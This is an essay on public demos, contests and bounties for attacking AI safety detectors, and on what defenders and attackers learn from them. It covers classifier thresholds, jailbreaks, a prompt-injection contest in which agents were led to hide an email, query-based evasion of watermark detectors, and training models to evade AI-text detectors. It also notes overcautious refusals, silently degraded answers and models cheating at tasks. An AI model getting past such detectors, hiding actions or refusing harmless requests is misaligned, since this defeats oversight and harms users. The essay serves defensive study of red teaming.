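# Public demos of AI safety detectors: what defenders and attackers learn when anyone may probe a defence

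## What a public detector demo is and who can see what

Companies that offer AI chatbots guard them with detectors, which are automated systems that flag an incoming message or an outgoing answer when it looks like an attack or like something the company forbids. A public demo is a live copy of a guarded chatbot that the owner lets anyone attack, usually for a fixed time. For example, a visitor might ask for a mustard recipe and get one, then ask how to make mustard gas and see a notice instead of an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses these two requests to show what the company's detector should allow and what it should stop.

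After two messages the visitor knows a little about what the detector flags, and after a few hundred she would know much more. If she finds a wording that gets past the detector and reports it, the company can close the gap before anyone uses it for harm. If she doesn't report it, she has practised evading detection at the company's expense. When Anthropic opened a week-long demo in February 2025, it said it wanted to test the system under real conditions before building it into its products.

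### Where the detector sits

The detector in the mustard example is a safety classifier, which checks a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. It is usually a separate AI system, often smaller than the chatbot it protects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built one. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model produce examples of each, reworded and translated those examples, and trained the classifiers on the result.

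In their system, an input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token (a word or a piece of one), the output classifier estimates again how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that estimate passes a set limit. Users can therefore start reading before the full answer has been checked, but the company cannot take back what they have already read.

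When separate classifiers read the prompt and the answer, a prompt can set up a code for the model to answer in, and the answer can look innocent to a classifier that never received the prompt. To fix this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with its prompt. Paid attackers found 13 serious holes in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That roughly halves the rate, though a ratio based on only two events is uncertain. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

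### What the threshold trades away

A classifier's raw product is a score, say a number *s* between 0 and 1. The company picks a threshold *t*, and the system blocks whenever *s* ≥ *t*. Two error rates depend on that choice:

- missed-attack rate = P(*s* < *t*, given that the input is harmful)
- false-positive rate = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given that the input is harmless)

A false positive is a harmless input that the detector flags. Lowering *t* can only move inputs from "pass" to "block", so the missed-attack rate falls or stays the same, and the false-positive rate rises or stays the same. To lower both rates at once, the company needs a classifier whose scores for harmful and harmless inputs overlap less.

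Even a small false-positive rate matters because nearly all conversations are harmless. If a chatbot handles a million conversations a day and 100 are attacks, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate blocks about 10,000 harmless conversations to catch at most 100 attacks. At a rate of 0.05%, it still blocks about 500 harmless conversations.

The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to outside attackers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so its success against those attackers is weak evidence about any product that people would want to use. An improved method covering the same forbidden topics reduced refusals to about 1.74%. A version that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. To choose thresholds for that version, the researchers tried many combinations and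 kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks in their test set without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. One limit was a rise of no more than 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

Cunningham and colleagues ease this trade-off by using two classifiers. The first uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one instead of refusing them. Because a false alarm at the first stage only adds computing time, the first threshold can be set low. In one version, about a tenth of all traffic went on to the second stage. In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot already computes as it writes. Anthropic reports that this design refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic on one of its models.

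Sometimes a company deliberately accepts false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities released to the public in June 2026. Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches only harmless material. The margin was so wide that when a writer asked the new model "What is protein?", the system sent the question to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time the article appeared, the question got a normal answer. Later in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

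### Queries, feedback and jailbreaks

A library chatbot that discusses detective novels can illustrate the remaining terms. It has a detector meant to stop it from giving away the endings. A query is one submission to the detector, together with whatever answer comes back. "Who is the murderer?" and "How long is this book?" would both be queries.

Feedback is what a user learns from the detector's answer. The answer may be a refusal alone, or a refusal with a reason ("spoiler") or a score (0.93). A score is much more useful to someone experimenting with wording, because it shows whether the last change helped even when the detector blocked both versions.

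The decision boundary separates the inputs that the detector flags from those it passes, and lies where the score equals the threshold. A reader at the library cannot look it up. She can only discover that "Who is the murderer?" and "Does the gardener appear in the last chapter?" fall on opposite sides, and infer that the boundary runs somewhere between them. Her query budget is the number of queries she can make before she runs out of money or time, or is banned. The library can shrink that budget with a rate limit, which caps the queries per account or address in a given time.

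A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. If the reader gets the ending of one novel by asking for a crossword clue about it, she has a jailbreak for that novel. If the crossword trick works on every novel in the catalogue, it is a universal jailbreak. If it also works on the chatbot in the next town's library, the jailbreak transfers.

Sharma and colleagues set a stricter standard for universal jailbreaks, which must reliably draw out detailed, specific harmful information on the vast majority of questions in a field. They focus on these because a novice attempting something complicated needs many correct answers and can't check them. The standard varies from claim to claim, however. Attackers in the bounty found five techniques against one of the two-stage systems Cunningham and colleagues tested. Each got answers to more than five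 of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. None counted as universal, since none got answers to all eight in similar detail.

Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed scale of severity for jailbreaks that are not universal. The draft scale it began with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners would score four things: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone else can get hold of it. By the last criterion, a jailbreak becomes more severe when somebody posts it online. The same flaw found through two demos could therefore cause quite different problems for their owners, depending on what each finder does with it.

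### Who gets in, and what comes back

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. It can take place through public demos, prize contests or vetted bounties, which pay approved people to find weaknesses. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan's new contest offers $300,000 for ways to jailbreak models from leading companies. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to the same model and classifiers that guard the company's most advanced product, with up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a public bounty for several kinds of safety problem but reserves jailbreaks for private campaigns that researchers must apply to join, according to Help Net Security's *Make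 OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026).

The table also covers access that nobody designed for attackers. An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and some developers let anyone download them. Contest rules vary, so the contest row lists the usual ones.

| Kind of access | Who gets in | Feedback | Frozen or updated | Bans |
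|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public demo | Anyone, for a fixed time | Block or answer, sometimes with a grade of the answer | Often frozen, so that everyone attacks the same target | Not for attacking, which is the purpose |
| Prize contest | Usually anyone who accepts the rules | Block or answer, usually with a verdict on whether the attack counts | Usually frozen for a round | For breaking the contest's rules |
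| Vetted bounty | Approved applicants, often under a non-disclosure agreement | Block or answer, with limited grading of submitted reports | A prototype, or the classifiers now in the product | Not for authorised attacks |
| Ordinary product | Any customer | A notice, often followed by a weaker model's answer | Updated at the company's choice | Yes, for repeated violations |
| API | Any developer with an account | A block, sometimes with a policy category and a short explanation | Updated at the company's choice | Yes, with warnings based on the whole account's traffic |
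| Government testing before release | Designated agencies | Direct access to model and safeguards, with company staff on hand | Updated in response to findings, then open to retesting | Not for agreed tests |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone | Everything, including scores and internal activations | Each copy stays as it was | Impossible |

The entries in the feedback column cover very different amounts of feedback. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to the vetted bounty that Sharma and colleagues ran. For most of the programme, participants were told only which of their submitted answers had reached half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and they had one retry. Visitors to the February 2025 demo could send an answer to an automated grader and learn whether it was detailed enough to count as harmful. Anthropic points out that a real attacker has no such grader and would have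 to follow the instructions to find out whether they work.

Ordinary customers can also see when a message is blocked. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a notice appears and a weaker model takes over. Users who turn this switching off can edit the message and try again. An honest chemist needs to be able to edit and retry after a false positive, but an attacker can do the same.

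Developers on the API get more information. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, shows that a refusal can name the policy area behind the block, such as "cyber" or "bio". To discourage large numbers of attempts, the company charges for some blocked requests even when the model has written nothing. It does this only in categories where it measures few false positives, to avoid billing too many innocent people.

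A company can also give no signal at all, which denies feedback to honest users as well as attackers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a plan to silently weaken its answers to some requests about building advanced language models. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust its answers, and within days the company made the restriction visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's admission that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

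The properties in the last two columns determine how long an attacker's knowledge stays useful. If the target is frozen, every query adds to what the attacker knows, whereas an update can make part of that knowledge useless. Bans limit how many queries an attacker can make. Anthropic warns users whose prompts appear to break its rules and may close the accounts of repeat offenders, who can appeal. Updates, warnings and bans don't affect someone who has downloaded the weights of both the model and the detector. That person can run them on their own machine, query them as often as they like and switch the detector off.

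Some detectors would be pointless if the public couldn't query them, such as watermark detectors, which check whether content carries a hidden statistical mark left by an AI generator. Owners of the classifiers that guard chatbots can choose whether to let anyone probe them, and people disagree about whether owners should. Supporters of open probing argue that many outsiders will find holes that the company's own testers miss, early enough to fix them. Opponents reply that every answer helps attackers locate the decision boundary and tune their methods, and that nobody can make attackers report what they find. Advocates of vetted access would admit only known outsiders, limit what they can query and set rules about what they may publish.

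## The case for letting anyone attack the detector

People who favour open probing argue that attackers will study the detector without permission, so its owner should find out first what they can do. They add that a large group of outsiders will find holes that staff miss, and will give customers and governments more to go on than the company's word. An invitation also protects honest testers, who could otherwise lose their accounts or be sued for the same work. These arguments are independent, and some support letting everyone test the detector much better than others do.

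### An enemy who knows the system

The oldest of these ideas comes from military cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for army ciphers in an article called "La cryptographie militaire". His second rule was that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key, a short piece of information that sender and receiver share, has to stay secret. Kerckhoffs wanted them to be able to change the key at will, so an army whose cipher manual falls into enemy hands can pick a new key and carry on. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put the principle as "the enemy knows the system", and most civilian cryptography follows it.

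Microsoft ran a contest partly in this spirit between December 2024 and February 2025. Entrants attempted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email, so that the system obeys them. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) listed the defences they would face, including a method of marking outside data so that the model can tell it from instructions, and a detector called PromptShield. Entrants could not look inside the detector. The company wanted better defences and wider awareness of the attacks, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025).

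A learned detector has nothing quite like Kerckhoffs's key. Its weights come nearest, since they can stay secret and they determine what the detector flags. But replacing them requires more training, and a detector trained on much the same examples will probably make many of the same mistakes. The threshold is easy to change, but changing it does little against an attacker who has found a wording that scores far below it. A wording that scores 0.1, for example, passes whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.3.

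Attackers don't need the weights anyway. They need only one harmful input that the detector misses. Suppose it misses a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.5%, the chance passes one half at the 139th attempt. By comparison, each guess at a modern 128-bit key has one chance in about 3 × 10³⁸ of being right. Real attempts on a detector aren't independent, because skilled attackers improve as they go and a hopeless idea fails every time, but correcting for this wouldn't close the gap between 139 and 10³⁸.

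Kerckhoffs's principle therefore applies only in part. Assuming that attackers know how the detector works is sensible, because employees talk and researchers publish, but that doesn't mean the owner should let everyone practise on it. Kerckhoffs never told armies to let the enemy try out messages on equipment with the current key in it, and a public demo is closer to that than to publishing a design.

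Supporters answer that a detector guarding a public chatbot already responds to anyone with an account, so determined attackers can practise there. A demo, they argue, adds people who would report a weakness. This is true, but a demo may also make practice easier, as Anthropic's did with its grader.

### How a standing contest works

The Arena is a permanent venue for this kind of practice, a website where people compete for prizes by attacking AI models. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, owns the site and launched it after the first contest to keep the testing going. In that contest, in September and October 2024, 631 people made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000 in prizes.

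*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which entrants attacked 13 models working as agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email or a code editor to carry out tasks. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the entrant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox. The entrant wins if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. Entrants could try repeatedly and see how the agent responded before submitting an attack for judging. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final answer concealed this.

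Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so the entrants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. The contest tested the models' own resistance rather than a separate detector, so its results apply to detectors only by analogy.

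Prize rules shape what entrants look for. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in March and April 2025, offered $171,800 from the UK government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Half was for leaderboards for the most successful attacks, $5,000 was for newcomers, and $10,000 was for people who found harmless requests that the models refused. A contest without a prize for finding such refusals would favour a model that refuses everything.

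Few people make a living this way. By June 2025, Gray Swan had paid out over $370,000 in total and hired more than ten entrants as contractors (Gray Swan, 2025). A security engineer at the games company Blizzard took on more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, less than $10 per challenge. He started because he enjoyed watching models fail, according to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a translated Forbes profile of the company.

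In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena around agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided the $300,000 for the opening contest, with new scenarios due each week until 2 November. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The new site therefore has beginners' challenges and training certificates. A person must operate every agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. Models without safeguards appear only in private arenas, for vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements.

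Under the terms Gray Swan posted for the Arena, entrants grant the company and its partners an irrevocable licence to use and share each entry "for any purpose". After the prompt injection contest, each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights. The British and American government institutes received all the attacks. The public got the test environment and 95 attacks on one Chinese model, Qwen, none of which worked on any closed model.

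There was a good reason to withhold the rest, since publishing those attacks would have helped people target companies that had never agreed to take part. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 44 attacks in their sample that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. But withholding the attacks means that only a few organisations see most of what entrants discover, even though anyone may enter the Arena.

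Forbes reports that Gray Swan also uses Arena data to train two of its products, an automated attacker called Shade and a safety classifier called Cygnal. Gray Swan had told entrants in the 2025 challenge that it "doesn't train our defenses on your attacks". It may have kept that challenge's attacks separate, or changed its practice later. Either way, volunteers who come to make AI safer are also supplying a vendor with training data, at a price the vendor sets.

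### What a crowd finds

Open entry is a way to find the few skilled attackers whom nobody can pick out beforehand, even if most entrants aren't any good. The top scorer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a company recruiting security testers would probably have overlooked. Gray Swan also counts writers and students among its strongest red teamers. In the prompt injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. Four of those groups each came from a single person, and the largest covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

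*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites published research in which outsiders testing released models found weaknesses in languages with little training data. They also found that customers could remove safeguards by training a model further through the company's own API. Longpre and colleagues doubt that any company's safety team is large or varied enough to represent its users around the world. Two firms with a commercial interest in outside testing, Gray Swan and HackerOne, agree. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* promises customers more than 23,000 people who "think differently than any internal team", though only 464 entered the prompt injection contest. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* calls the outsiders' mindset an essential complement to that of the people who build the defences.

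The best evidence against them comes from GPT-Red, an automated attacker built by OpenAI. OpenAI trained it by having it attack other models while they learned to resist, using as much computing power as some of the company's largest projects of this type. It then ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the prompt injection contest, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. An early version also found a type of attack that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). A type with the same name had the highest success rate in the public contest, and a company has less reason to invite public attacks if it can find the same ones itself.

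These are OpenAI's own figures, and the sixe of the machine's advantage depends on how many tries each side had. The Arena's rules also put the crowd at a disadvantage by forbidding automated tools, which criminals can use. Few companies could afford to train an attacker like GPT-Red, and OpenAI itself needed scenarios from a public contest to show how good its attacker was.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, offer some further support for open probing. The model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections, but about 3.8% of what The Decoder calls "stronger" injections succeeded. The two figures may come from different tests. Still, a model that has learned to resist one attacker's methods could well show such a gap, and the remedy would be to find people who think differently to attack it. A company could look for them among vetted applicants,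 but it would have to know whom to invite, and the Melbourne lawyer might never have applied.

### Checking the company's claims

A company that tests its own detector chooses the attackers, the questions and the results it publishes. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who adapted to a defence easily beat systems with a reported attack success rate of zero. Longpre and colleagues quote the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and other civil society groups, who objected to companies that "mark their own homework". An outsider's successful attack can refute a company's claim of robustness even if the company doesn't welcome the result.

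However, a contest's independence is limited by that of its organiser. Gray Swan gets most of its revenue from AI companies. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and chairs the committee that oversees the safety of OpenAI's major releases. The paper on the prompt injection contest has co-authors who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Some features of the contests make favouritism harder. Entrants saw the models under random aliases, so they couldn't go easy on a sponsor. In the 2025 challenge, experts from the British and American institutes heard appeals against the automated judges' decisions. Amazon helped design the scenarios for the prompt injection contest, yet 51% of the attacks that the researchers replayed against its Nova 1 Premier succeeded, the second-worst result among the 15 models tested.

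In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests (Gray Swan, 2026). The company pays for the tests itself, keeps editorial control and has published a conflict-of-interest policy. But most of its income comes from AI companies, so they still pay indirectly. In early results from a test of how often models cheat at their tasks, models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both customers, cheated least. That ranking may be accurate. Outsiders can at least examine the published results, which they usually can't do with a company's internal tests.

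Contests that vendors run on their own products deserve more suspicion. Cato Networks, a security company, offered $10,000 to each of the first three people to defeat AgentSense, its tool for monitoring AI agents, and promised to fix any flaws they found. TechRadar's *This security company is offering $10,000 to anyone able to hack* suggests that Cato ran the contest partly for early publicity. If nobody claims such a prize, the product may be strong, or the people who could have defeated it may have had better-paid work to do.

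### Permission to test

Attacking a commercial chatbot without an invitation usually breaks its terms of service, whatever the motive. When Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies in 2024, they knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and he spent hundreds of dollars on new accounts.

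People who probe a system also risk being sued under American law. Companies can sue over unauthorised access to a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and over getting around technical protections on copyrighted work under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from older fields of computer security. Their nearest example from AI is OpenAI's allegation, in a copyright case, that the New York Times hacked its product.

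They also report that fear of suspension pushes researchers towards harmless topics and leads some to share findings only with close contacts. The evidence is informal, drawn from conversations among the researchers and their colleagues. It leaves out people who gave up such work altogether, so it could understate the problem.

Their remedy is two promises from each company, known as safe harbors. Under the legal one, the company would not sue people who test in good faith, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under the technical one, it would try not to penalise their accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. About 350 researchers signed an open letter asking for these protections, according to the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*.

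Some of this has happened. OpenAI extended its existing promise to cover research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that any organisation can adopt. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne built on a 2022 policy in which the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek charges under the computer fraud law over good-faith security research. Under that policy a company can still sue a researcher or close their account, and a company's promise not to sue doesn't prevent prosecution.

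One objection is that attackers will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who misused a flaw or hid it could still face legal action. That works for lawsuits, because a court can look back over the whole episode, but it works less well for bans. A company has to decide whether to ban a suspicious account while the queries are still arriving, and if it waits for proof of bad faith, the attacker keeps learning about the detector.

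Longpre and colleagues admit that telling the two groups apart is difficult. One of their solutions is to let universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers, who would use accounts traceable to the institution. The company would no longer choose its critics, but vetting would return, and an unknown amateur with no institution would be no better off. A public demo avoids having to separate the groups by authorising everyone in advance, but the permission normally covers only the demo. A visitor who wants to try the same trick on the finished product needs a new promise from the company first.

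## The case for keeping outsiders away from the detector

Anyone who can test a detector can keep changing an input until it passes. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) bases the best-known argument for closed detectors on this observation. The paper covers tools that judge whether an AI system made or altered a photo, video or recording. Journalists, human rights groups and social networks all want such tools, but wider access also makes the tools easier for forgers to evade.

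### How the dilemma arose

Leibowicz and colleagues consulted ten people, including newsroom researchers, machine learning researchers, technology company staff and human rights experts, in three one-hour workshops. Their paper organises expert opinion about what different people would do with different kinds of access, and they didn't test it by attacking any detectors.

To make that concrete, they invented six characters. Nation-state Nancy runs a team of top researchers for a military intelligence agency. Market-manipulator Mike has similar skills and may need to fool trading programs for only a fraction of a second. Propagandist Paul and Bully Bob can use only apps that others have made. The other two mean no harm. Researcher Roberta publishes ways to defeat detectors because she thinks this leads to better ones, and Open Ophelia, a student, plans to build Roberta's code into a free video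 editor to make funny clips. Bob can then use the finished editor to evade detectors without understanding how it does so.

That chain is the most useful part of the exercise because it shows how giving skilled, well-meaning people access can end up helping unskilled, malicious ones. It depends on Roberta publishing her methods. Contest organizers can break the chain by withholding the winning attacks, as Gray Swan largely did, though they can't stop entrants from talking about them.

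The paper also ranks five levels of exposure. The owner can publish the trained detector, let anyone query it, publish the design without the weights, limit queries to approved users, or keep even the detector's existence secret. For open queries, Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that a forger needs to test 1,000 variations on average to beat a detector that catches 99.9% of fakes. This calculation again treats attempts as independent, which real ones aren't. In their example, Nancy's contractors post altered copies of a video to a social network until one appears without a warning label. They don't need a demo, because the presence or absence of a label already shows whether a copy was detected.

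Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that no approach is best. Secrecy helps against attackers, but if owners share too little, fewer people study detection and most defenders go without the latest tools. They recommend "goldilocks exposure", which means using the strongest detectors sparingly and making weaker ones more widely available. Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, discussed the question at a workshop of about 50 organisations. They worried that journalists and campaigners, especially in poorer countries, would have only the tools that are easiest to fool.

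That worry applies less to the safety classifiers that guard chatbots. A journalist has to query a deepfake detector to benefit from it, but a safety classifier can protect people who have never heard of it. The public therefore loses less when testers are kept out, which makes secrecy easier to defend for safety classifiers than for deepfake detectors, where the argument began.

### Four claims in one argument

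Applied to a public demo of a safety classifier, the argument for closing it needs four claims to be true:

- Access gives attackers information about the detector.
- They couldn't get that information elsewhere at a similar cost.
- What they learn still works on the detector in the finished product.
- The resulting harm is greater than the benefit to the defender.

The argument fails if any of these assumptions is false. For example, closing a demo protects very little if attackers can learn just as much from the product.

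### Two contests to break a watermark

There is good evidence that access to a defence gives outsiders information about it, some of it from before modern chatbots. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to break six anti-piracy technologies. Four were watermarks, hidden signals in a recording that a player would check to see whether copying was allowed. SDMI offered $10,000 for breaking each technology and gave entrants about three weeks.

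For each watermark, entrants received one song with and without the mark, and a second song with the mark only. They had to alter the second song so that it sounded the same but SDMI's detector no longer found the mark. They could submit attempts to an online checker, which security researchers call an oracle, to learn whether they had succeeded. SDMI didn't explain how the watermarks worked.

Under these conditions, a team from Princeton, Rice and Xerox produced attacks on all four watermarks that the checker accepted, as Craver, McGregor and colleagues report in *Reading Between the Lines*. By comparing the sample files, the team also worked out much of one watermark's design, which led them to a matching patent and the probable name of the company behind the watermark.

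The team got less far with the other two technologies, which were meant to stop people from making their own mixes of songs on CD. For one, the checker was broken and SDMI never repaired it. The team decoded part of the hidden data from samples but couldn't establish how it related to the disc. For the other, SDMI supplied a checker but no music, and the team decided not to analyse it. Having both samples and the checker's answers evidently mattered to the team's progress.

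Accounts differ on how much the checker revealed. The Register's *How the hack SDMI challenge was run* (2000) reported that failure messages seemed to include a number, which probably showed how much of the watermark the entrant had removed. The Princeton team complained that a failure message didn't tell them whether the watermark had survived or the sound quality had dropped too far. Their complaint appears in a Q&A that Horns forwarded to a cryptography mailing list (*Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge*, 2000).

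The two sides also disagreed about the result. SDMI's director, Leonardo Chiariglione, said that three of the six technologies had survived 447 submissions, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000). SDMI's rules required an attack to pass the checker, satisfy expert listeners and work on other songs. Salon's *SDMI* (2000) reported that attacks on all three remaining watermarks had passed the checker, and that two of the watermarks survived only because of the later tests. The listeners rejected one attack by two votes to one, and the other apparently worked on at least one of three songs but not all.

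The Princeton team replied that the question was whether pirates could defeat the watermarks in use, and that it had shown they could. It had turned down the prize money, which required keeping the findings confidential, and understood that SDMI no longer counted it as an entrant. Even the founder of Blue Spike, whose watermark had officially survived, doubted that the tests proved it secure. In April 2001, team member Edward Felten announced at a workshop that the team would not present its paper there. The paper appeared at a USENIX security conference later that year, so SDMI's confidentiality terms kept little of the research secret.

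A second contest shows more clearly how much a large number of queries helps an attacker. ECRYPT, a European network of cryptology researchers, organised Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS), which began in December 2005. It published three small greyscale photographs containing an invisible mark. Entrants had to make the mark unreadable while keeping the picture quality above 30 decibels. On this scale, each additional 10 decibels means that the average squared difference from the marked picture is ten times smaller. After each upload, the website reported whether the mark was still there and the picture's quality.

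At first the BOWS contest site accepted 40 queries a day from each internet address, and for six weeks nobody removed the mark from all three pictures. In January the organisers raised the limit to 5,000. This may have contributed to the successes that followed, although entrants had also had more time to think. In *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, Westfeld (2006) describes his first success in February and a much better result later, using about 100,000 queries per picture. From a single address, that many queries would take nearly seven years at 40 a day, but about 33 days at 3,000 a day, the limit from the end of March.

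Westfeld's final pictures scored between 57 and 61 decibels. Even at the lowest score, the average squared difference from the original was about 500 times smaller than the contest allowed, and he left more than 95% of the pixels unchanged. His first attempt at this type of attack had failed because the detector's answers seemed to contradict each other, which delayed his success. He thought that part of the detector was probably randomizing its decision boundary.

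ECRYPT kept the watermark's design secret for the first three months of the contest. *How we broke the BOWS watermark* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) describes how the winners reconstructed important parts of the design before their main attack. Westfeld ran his most successful attack after ECRYPT had published the design, but believed he could have reached the same quality without it. These results suggest that hiding how a detector works may give a company little protection if it answers thousands of queries a day.

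The organisers were still pleased. Piva and Barni, in *Design and analysis of the first BOWS Contest*, call it "a great success" and say that it confirmed the threat from attacks that query a detector repeatedly. ECRYPT ran a second contest from July 2007 to April 2008, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society. BOWS used a method from the research literature, and ECRYPT wanted to learn how hard it was to break. But the companies behind SDMI hoped to sell the technologies they were testing, so a successful attack was much worse for them.

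These results don't carry over directly to chatbots. An attacker can make one pixel slightly darker and see whether the detector's answer changes, but can't change text in such small steps. Replacing a word may change the meaning of a request, and a request that no longer asks for anything harmful is useless to the attacker even if the detector lets it through.

### Training a model against the detector's score

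In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to evade detectors of AI-written text, which score how human a passage looks. They had the model write two continuations of the same opening, scored both with a detector, and trained the model to prefer the one that looked more human. After enough of these pairs, the model wrote less detectable text without the detector having to score each new passage.

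Most of the results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random AI-written passage as more machine-like than a random human-written one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RoBERTa-large | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.63, or 0.30 when the model could drift further from its original writing |
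| Originality, a commercial product | AUROC on creative writing | 0.94 | 0.85 after one round, 0.71 after two |
| Originality | AI texts caught, with false positives held at 1% | 89% | 32% after one round, 23% after two |

An AUROC of 0.30 means the detector usually judged the machine's writing more human than people's. A useful attack needed fewer than 10,000 queries, which typically cost under $150 for the commercial detectors. Text quality suffered only a little if the researchers kept the model close to its original behaviour. GPT-4 slightly preferred the trained model's writing, while human judges slightly preferred the original model's.

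Some of the detectors in this experiment were old (RoBERTa-large dates from 2019), but later researchers got similar results with newer language models. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), this kind of training lowered detectors' performance by 5 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the type of text. One detector, Mage, had caught 99% of AI texts at a 5% false-positive rate, but it caught fewer than 20% of those from the trained models.

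Nicks and colleagues concluded that people should stop relying on such detectors and that reliable detection might be impossible in practice. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) partly rebut this in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*. When they repeated the attack, the AUROC of the detector FastDetectGPT fell from 0.65 to 0.35, but that of a detector that compares writing style fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

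The style detector had an advantage because it was given 100 examples of the original model's writing. But a detector that used the same examples to compare meaning instead of style scored below 0.7, so the examples alone don't explain the result. Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a tool that rewrites machine text in the style of a particular human author, and its output evaded every detector they tried, including the style detector. Detection recovered when the detectors could analyze several texts from the same source together.

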